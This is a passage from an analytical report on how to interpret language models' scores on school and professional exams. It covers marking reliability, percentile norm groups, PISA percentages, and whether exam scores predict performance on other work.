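Models also lost some marks for reasons that have little to do with how well they know the subject. Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks for the last mathematics question because it used a symbol from university mathematics. Other models used methods from outside the school syllabus, which can lose marks even when the answer is right. These deductions make sense if the exam is meant to certify that a student has learned the syllabus, but they are construct-irrelevant variance if the score is supposed to measure mathematical ability.

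In the same report, the mathematics educator Wu Kang predicted that AI would get full marks on an ordinary gaokao mathematics paper in about a year. A week earlier, an article on the technology news site Zhidongxi, *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026), had already given Tencent's assistant Yuanbao 150 out of 150. The article used questions that people had recalled online, and one of them had a misprint that gave a variable the wrong letter. It also focuses on Yuanbao and doesn't name most of the competitors, so it is closer to a product review than a controlled comparison.

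### Whether the mark is right

A marker only has to find the chosen letter in a multiple-choice item, but marking a proof or an essay takes judgement. Teachers have learned to judge answers that students write, and a model's answer may be unlike any of them, so the validity of a model's score depends partly on the marking.

The Yuanbao test shows that a perfect mark can hide flawed reasoning. One question asked which statements about a line crossing three circles were true. Yuanbao claimed that exactly five lines met a certain condition, when there were more, but it lost no marks because the statement it was checking only required more than three. In a question that asked for a single number, it left out part of the proof but got the number right. Zhidongxi points out these gaps and accepts them, as a real examiner would have to, because neither format gives marks for working. A student who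 gets full marks on such questions may also have gaps in their reasoning, but examiners know from experience how much a student's right answer usually implies.

Essays raise a different problem, because a model can write any number of them and their quality may vary. A former head of a gaokao essay-marking group read two Yuanbao essays on similar themes. She found the first solid but short of new ideas, and thought the second would probably earn full or nearly full marks. A student hands in only one essay, so an evaluator who asks a model for several and reports the best is not giving it the same test. Even a single attempt may be well above or below the model's usual standard. In the newspaper's test, the eight models' essays received between 53 and 57 marks out of 60, and two markers could easily differ by that much on the same essay.

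Lei and colleagues arranged the most thorough marking of any gaokao test described here. They recruited 54 experienced gaokao examiners and didn't tell them that the answers came from AI. At least three teachers marked each question, and the researchers averaged their marks and had answers re-marked when the marks differed widely. They warned that marks for the Chinese essays could be off by one or two points, because examiners normally also judge the handwriting.

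The examiners found some of the models' odd answers hard to mark under the marking rules. One model used an argument about parallels to conclude that two things were perpendicular. Another made mistakes in its working but still got the right result. A third quoted an ancient Chinese poem that doesn't exist, and a fourth copied out a whole passage when the question asked for a short summary. Lei and colleagues think such answers mislead markers who give credit for steps, and so make markers disagree more than they do about students' work.

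Their main statistic doesn't establish that, however. The "inconsistent score rate" is

ISR = (number of scores with |s − μ| > σ) / (number of scores)

Here s is a score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for one model in one subject. The researchers report a rate above 32% and treat it as high, but in any normal distribution about 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. The rate also can't show how far apart the examiners were, because if every disagreement became ten times larger, σ would grow by the same factor and the rate would stay the same.

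The highest rate, 41.18% for one model in politics, would match 7 scores out of 17. If the set was that small, about 5 would be normal, and the extra 2 could be chance. A better test would report the average gap in marks between two teachers, both for models' answers and for students' answers to the same questions. The examples of strange answers are still good evidence that the problem exists, though not of its size.

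Marks may also depend on whether markers know that a model wrote the answers. For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, researchers copied ChatGPT's answers onto a university exam sheet so that the markers couldn't recognise them, and ChatGPT earned 20.5 points out of 40. When GPT-4 came out, they repeated the test and it earned 24, about as much as the average student. This time the markers knew the answers were GPT-4's, so their expectations may explain part of the 3.5-point improvement.

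For *SciEx*, Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) asked lecturers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to mark models' answers to 154 questions from their own computer science exams. The lecturers marked as they would for students and didn't see the models' names. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, earned 59.4% of the marks, compared with 45.3% for the average student. These are university exams and models from early 2024, but the method would suit a school exam well because the markers had usually written the questions themselves.

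### Models as markers

Human marking is slow, so researchers often use a model instead. In the Karlsruhe study, the best automatic marker's scores correlated at 0.948 with the lecturers' scores, but its prompts included reference answers and examples of answers that lecturers had already marked, which a benchmark builder may not have.

Takami and colleagues made a similar comparison on Japan's ninth-grade assessment. Two of the researchers, one a former schoolteacher, marked the open-ended answers of 11 models, as did GPT-4o. Across the models, the correlation between the human marks and GPT-4o's marks was 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and practically zero in Japanese.

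GPT-4o marked the ten open-ended science items much more strictly than the researchers did. The models averaged 56% with the researchers' marks and 46% with GPT-4o's. The choice of marker changes the comparison with students, who got 57.7%. Six of the 11 models beat the students under human marking, but only three did under GPT-4o's. GPT-5, for example, got 75% from the human markers and 50% from GPT-4o. In the Brazilian study of written exams, the automatic marker's mistakes were mostly too lenient, so an evaluator can't apply one standard correction.

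Japanese had only four open-ended items. The human markers gave eight of the 11 models 25%, and GPT-4o gave every model either 0% or 25%. With so little variation, the correlation of zero is almost no evidence of whether GPT-4o can mark Japanese. It is as likely to come from the shortage of items as from bad marking.

The human markers weren't a perfect standard either. They agreed on seven of GPT-5's ten mathematics answers, yet their kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0. The figures in the paper fit only one pattern, in which one marker accepted all ten answers and the other accepted seven. If one marker accepts every answer and the other accepts 70%, they will agree on 70% whatever the answers are. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.7, the same as the observed agreement, so κ is 0. The two markers may have agreed for good reasons, but these ten answers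 can't show it. Takami and colleagues call their human marking preliminary, and outside examiners would make a better check.

### A percentile needs a norm group

In the Karlsruhe exams, lecturers turned marks into grades partly according to how well the students had done. Claude's 59.4% became a respectable 2.4 on the German scale, where 1.0 is the best grade and 4.0 is the lowest pass. The same percentage on an easier exam could be a poor result.

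Percentiles show how a model's score compares with those of other candidates. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had reached about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics, the 93rd on SAT reading and writing, and the 90th on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers.

Some of the percentiles were very imprecise because Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take in university-level subjects, have only five grades. GPT-4 got the top grade in biology, but 15% of candidates do, so it could have been anywhere from the 85th percentile to the 100th. In English literature it got a 2, which put it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

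The same model could also look strong or weak depending on who else takes the test. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for school students, and OpenAI estimated that this was between the 6th and 12th percentile. The AMC 10 has different questions from the SAT, but its entrants are also a more select group, so the same level of skill corresponds to a lower percentile among them.

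*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) examined how much the choice of comparison group contributed to the best-known result. The bar exam is for law graduates, but the argument applies equally to school exams. GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it got its percentile figure. Martínez found that 298 was close to the 90th percentile on an unofficial conversion chart based on a February exam in Illinois.

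Many of the candidates who take the exam in February failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 284 first-time candidates and 426 repeat candidates. The same score looked much less impressive against other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
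| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

There was no published distribution for first-time candidates, so Martínez had to estimate one. The average was 287.6, and the scores were assumed to follow a normal curve. The standard deviation then comes from the pass rate:

σ = (x − μ)/z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average score, and z is the number of standard deviations between them, calculated from the observed failure rate by assuming that scores follow a normal curve. On the resulting scale, the most common pass mark, 270, is at the 31st percentile and GPT-4's score is at the 62nd. So of 100 first-time candidates, 69 pass, and 62 − 31 = 31 of those score below GPT-4. This puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile (31/69) among people who passed. The paper's abstract gives the 48th, but its table matches this calculation.

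Which of these percentiles to use depends on the purpose. A law school might compare the model with all July candidates, while a client choosing between a model and a lawyer would care more about people who passed. "The top 10% of test takers" suggests a general comparison that the February figures don't support.

Martínez also checked the score itself and got almost the same multiple-choice result, with 75.6% of answers correct in the new trials and 75.7% in the original ones. But the wording of the instructions had a large effect. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and a tailored prompt. Among July candidates, those scores are at the 70th and 95th percentiles on the multiple-choice half.

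The essay score was harder to defend. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays had no training as bar examiners and didn't use the official marking guidelines. Official markers practise on 30 sample essays until they give consistent marks. The lawyers compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. At first, the lawyers also knew which essays GPT-4 had written. Essays make up half of the exam, so both the total score of 298 and its percentile are uncertain.

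### Why 85% correct is not a PISA score

International surveys can also cause confusion because their published results don't look like marks. According to the OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023), GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, while students solved 51% on average. Both models did better than the average student in reading and science. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-4 scored 85% in reading and 84% in science, up from 73% and 66% for GPT-3.5.

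Not all of the OECD's figures match. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* puts the earlier mathematics result at 28% and dates it to March 2022, several months before ChatGPT was available. The version of the post on the education website EdCentral gives 46% for the later test. GPT-4 improved in both accounts, but by 5 percentage points in one and 18 in the other. Different tasks or different scoring could explain this. These models are several generations old, so their scores matter here only as an example of what a percentage can show.

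A percentage score depends on which items are in the test. In the Rasch model, an average student (θ = 0) has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with difficulty −1 and a 27% chance with difficulty 1. The same student would therefore score about 73% on a test made up of the easier items and 27% on one made up of the harder items. PISA uses item response theory to account for differences between items, but the items' estimated properties may not hold for a language model.

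Equal gains in percentage score also don't represent equal gains in ability. If all items are equally difficult, raising a score from 50% to 55% requires an increase of 0.20 in ability (θ). Raising it from 90% to 95% requires 0.75, nearly four times as much.

In its summary of the 2025 PISA results, the OECD equates a 28-point fall in its member countries' average reading score between 2015 and 2025 with about a year and a half of learning. That conversion applies to points on PISA's scale. GPT-4's 12-point lead over GPT-3.5 in reading is in percentage points, so it can't be read as most of a school year. The OECD has since developed separate AI Capability Indicators to describe what AI systems can do. It first presented them in a separate report, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*.

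## Whether exam scores predict what else a model can do

Universities use entrance exams to predict how applicants will do on their courses. Researchers can test these predictions by comparing the scores with the students' grades a year later. The College Board, which owns the SAT, did this for more than 223,000 students who entered 171 American colleges in 2017. In *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention to the Second Year* (2019), Westrick, Marini and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.51 between SAT scores and first-year grades, so a student one standard deviation above the average on the SAT can expect grades about half a standard deviation above the average. The correlation is corrected for range restriction, because colleges mostly admit applicants with high scores and a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample has a similar score.

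School grades predicted first-year grades about as well as the SAT did, with a correlation of 0.53. Combining the two raised the correlation to 0.61 and the share of variation explained from about 28% for school grades alone to 37%. The SAT therefore adds information beyond school grades, though most of the variation remains unexplained.

All of this evidence comes from students. As Sühr and colleagues argue, evaluators would have to establish the connection afresh for language models.

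### A case where human tests failed to predict

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined whether scores on questionnaires, rather than exams, predict how models behave on related tasks. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then set a task for each test. The models wrote reference letters for men and women (sexism), recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to a new city (racism), and gave advice on everyday dilemmas (moral values).

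Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people, but they didn't predict how the models behaved in the tasks. For sexism and racism, models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more prejudice in the task.

With only 17 models, a true correlation of zero could easily produce a result anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the weaker negative correlations may be due to chance. Behaviour is also hard to predict from attitudes. A model may have learned to reject offensive statements without learning to write fair letters, but learning polite responses wouldn't enable it to solve a chemistry problem. Still, the study shows that tests can agree with one another and fail to predict behaviour, so an exam's agreement with other benchmarks isn't enough to show that it predicts what else a model can do.

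### Rating what each question demands

Even within one exam, an average score is a poor predictor of how a model will do on a particular question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of AIME problems. Someone who knows only this figure has to give the model a 79.8% chance of solving each problem, including the very easy and very hard ones. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to make better predictions by rating what each question requires.

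They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how long a competent person would need to answer the question and how unusual it is, since a model may remember a familiar one. Another measure, from 0 to 100, covers how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75.

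For example, in a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. As a rule of thumb, with each step up a scale, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer the question. The knowledge levels run roughly from primary school to graduate study.

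GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed the cases where they disagreed widely. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is considered good.

The researchers measure a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions for natural science correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding thousands of level-5 questions would push the percentage below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. The levels come from written descriptions, not from test takers' answers as in item response theory, so a model's ability doesn't change when the researchers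 add other models to the comparison.

These profiles can explain a failure as well as predict it. In the researchers' simplified example, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires a 4 on the second ability and the model has only a 2.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each of 15 models to predict, from ratings of a question, whether the model would answer it correctly. They tested each program on pairs of questions, one that the model had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, and checked whether the program gave the first a better chance. Guessing would be right half the time. Averaged over the models, the programs were right 84% of the time on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new kinds of task and 75% on benchmarks not used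 in training. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks but much worse on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe* says the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably the same measure rather than the share of forecasts that came true, since GPT-4o's result on familiar tasks was also 88%.

The results may also look a little better than they should. GPT-4o rated the questions and helped to mark the answers, and it was also one of the 15 models tested. The researchers removed about 12% of the questions because GPT-4o and a second marker didn't clearly agree about an answer, and such questions may be harder to predict. Still, the fall from 84% to 75% gives some idea of how much predictive power is lost between one benchmark and another, even when the predictions use far more information than an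 exam score.

### What exam questions demand

Four of the 20 benchmarks came from AGIEval, the collection of admission and qualification tests. They used questions from the SAT, the American law school admission test (LSAT), the GRE and GMAT graduate admission tests, and a civil service examination. Only the SAT is for school students, but the other three benchmarks show problems that can affect exam questions in general.

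The civil service questions are supposed to test logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that they also made considerable demands on nearly every other scale, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. Those demands include specialised knowledge and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), according to Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*. A model may reason well but get a question wrong because it lacks a fact. If the score is meant to measure logic, such errors add construct-irrelevant variance.

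The GRE and GMAT mathematics questions had low demands throughout. They can show that a model can solve easy problems, but they can't distinguish strong models from one another. The demands of the LSAT questions varied more.

Hardly any of the 20 benchmarks demanded much verbal expression or understanding of other people, partly because the researchers excluded tasks that require long answers or have several good ones. Exam benchmarks often leave out essays too, which makes their scores a poor guide to how well a model writes.

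Two tests with the same label can also differ widely in difficulty. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another. In the version of their paper published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou and colleagues use 20 further reasoning benchmarks to examine such conflicting results. An evaluator who wants to use an exam score to predict performance on a new task therefore has to compare the demands of the two as well as their labels.

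### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews two studies that measured this. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests across 591 models, and attributed about two-thirds of the variation in scores to a single factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability".

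The correlations are real, but they don't show that a single ability causes them. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also rise together, because both increase with age. The equivalent of age for a language model is the amount of computation used to train it. More computation could improve one general ability that every test requires, or many separate skills at once, and test scores would rise together in either case.

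Suppose training compute is the only thing that links the scores on tests A and B. The correlation between the tests is then

r(A,B) = r(A,C) × r(B,C)

where C is the logarithm of training compute. If each test has a correlation of 0.85 with compute, the correlation between them will be 0.72, almost the same as Ilić and Gignac's average, even though the tests share no ability at all.

If the observed correlation is higher, an evaluator can estimate what remains after removing the effect of compute:

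r(A,B | C) = (r(A,B) − r(A,C) × r(B,C)) / √((1 − r(A,C)²)(1 − r(B,C)²))

If the two tests' scores correlate at 0.80 and each still correlates at 0.85 with training compute, the partial correlation between them is 0.0775/0.2775, or about 0.28. Among models trained with the same amount of compute, a high score on one test would then be only a weak sign of a high score on the other.

Size alone probably doesn't explain why scores on different tests are so strongly correlated. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters accounted for only 25% of the variation in their general factor. If each test score depended on size that weakly, and nothing else linked the scores, their average correlation would be about 0.25 instead of the observed 0.73. But the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of training compute, which also depends on how much text a model learns from.

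### Separating size from capability

Test scores are evidence of a specific ability only if they correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of that ability than with scores on unrelated tests. Kearns points out that if scores on two mathematics tests correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz, researchers have no grounds for saying that either test measures mathematical reasoning rather than general success on benchmarks.

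Psychologists usually look for such patterns with a factor model, which extends the linear equation for a single item to many scores and several capabilities:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying capabilities, L holds the loading of each score on each capability, and e is measurement error. Kearns objects that this equation omits the model's size. Size affects nearly every score, so the analysis tends to produce one dominant factor that mostly reflects size, which researchers may mistake for general intelligence.

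Ruan and colleagues summarised each of 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks in three numbers, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. They then related these numbers to training compute and used them to predict scores on other tasks. Their method includes model size but has no separate term for measurement error, so quirks of a particular benchmark, such as mistakes in its answer key, can affect the estimates of capability.

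Kearns combined the two methods in his structured capabilities model, in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores, with some error. He fitted all three statistical models to a public leaderboard's results for open language models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. His model described the scores better than the factor model, after allowing for complexity, and did not produce the dominant factor that had stood in for size. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

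This is good evidence that researchers should include size when they look for abilities in benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that the capabilities in the model are the ones users care about, because all the predictions were about other benchmark tasks. Kearns also notes that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, which restricts the range of scores much as college admissions do.

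### Exam success beside other work in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on real work by giving them tasks from its staff. The first full round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), included jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find background information and use tools, as an employee would. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

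A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, would not have predicted this gap, because the two models score about the same on it.

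Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' benchmark scores can differ from their performance at work. Benchmark builders prefer tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for the tests, which the researchers compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT. School exams have both problems. However, the study's tasks come from one organisation with unusual work, so the results may be a poor guide to how the models would do in a hospital or a law firm.

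A model with a high score can also be unreliable on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues (2026) made *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy, much as Davis had recommended a decade earlier. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question.

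The size of that fall depends on whether a model keeps failing the same questions. If it always failed the same 3% of questions, it would score 97% however often it took the test. If it had an independent 3% chance of error on every attempt, it would answer a question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). In the second case, a person who asks for similar help every day is therefore more likely to see a failure than a single exam score suggests. In the study, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which an exam benchmark doesn't measure if its builder has removed the pictures.

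Earlier models also varied between attempts on a school exam. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) tested o1-preview and GPT-4o on the Dutch Mathematics B exam more than once. They got some questions right on one attempt and wrong on a later one. The researchers also repeated one difficult question 250 times to see whether the most common answer would be correct. Predicting everyday performance therefore takes several attempts, even though a fair comparison with students uses only one.

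### Tracking progress and choosing a model

Exam scores may still be useful, because models that do better on exams have generally done better at other things. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to hand parts of his job over to AI, which failed every task. By October, the leading models were earning about two-thirds of the marks on a larger set of Epoch's tasks. Exam scores rose over the same period, so anyone following them would have been right to expect improvement in other work. Hardt similarly defends benchmarks as a way to rank models rather than measure them.

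The defence works best for models that are far apart. The 15 models in the study by Zhou and colleagues ranged from 10% to 84% correct, and few people would hesitate over which of those two to use. But users usually choose between several recent models, whose exam scores are close together, and range restriction then weakens the correlation. If r is the correlation among all models, and u is the spread of exam scores in the smaller group divided by the spread among all models, the correlation in the smaller group is

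r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

This assumes that the relationship between exam scores and the other task is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. With r = 0.80 and u = 0.25, r′ is 0.20/0.63, or about 0.32. An exam could therefore track ten years of progress well but be of little help in identifying this month's best model. Saturation weakens prediction further, because chance then accounts for more of the remaining differences in score.

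The best model overall may not be the best for a particular job. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A software company that used mathematics exams to choose between them could easily pick the model that is worse at programming.

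### What a study of one exam would need

A housing charity that wants a model to summarise tenants' letters could use a reading exam to choose one if exam scores were shown to predict good summaries. To test this, researchers would first need to define a good summary, for example as one that gives every deadline correctly and includes every request. They would then give a range of models a new reading exam and a set of real letters, with the tenants' permission. At least two people who didn't know the exam scores or the models' names would check each summary. If these markers often disagreed, the measured correlation between exam scores and summary quality would be too low, even if the exam were a good predictor.

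The number of models matters as much as the number of letters. With 17 models and an observed correlation of 0.50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.79, so the exam could be a nearly useless predictor or a very good one. With 60 models, the interval runs from 0.28 to 0.67. Both calculations treat the models as independent, so the interval would be much wider if the 60 models came from six families. Some of the models would also have to be close to the standard the charity is considering, because a correlation that depends on very weak models wouldn't help it choose.

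The researchers should also check whether the exam improves on predictions the charity could make for free from a model's release date, training compute and general benchmark scores, as the SAT improved on predictions from school grades. If it doesn't, the charity could ignore the exam. Ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues could help explain a weak result. They might show, for instance, that a tenancy letter demands more attention to scattered details than a short story does.

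Sühr and colleagues, following the psychologist Paul Meehl, want researchers to put their theories in "grave danger" of being proved wrong. Here the researchers could publish forecasts for models not yet tested on the letters and state how large an error would count as failure. They should include models released after the study began, because the charity will be choosing among those. A college can use past results because its applicants change little from year to year, but a new language model may have learned from different data or been specially prepared for exams.
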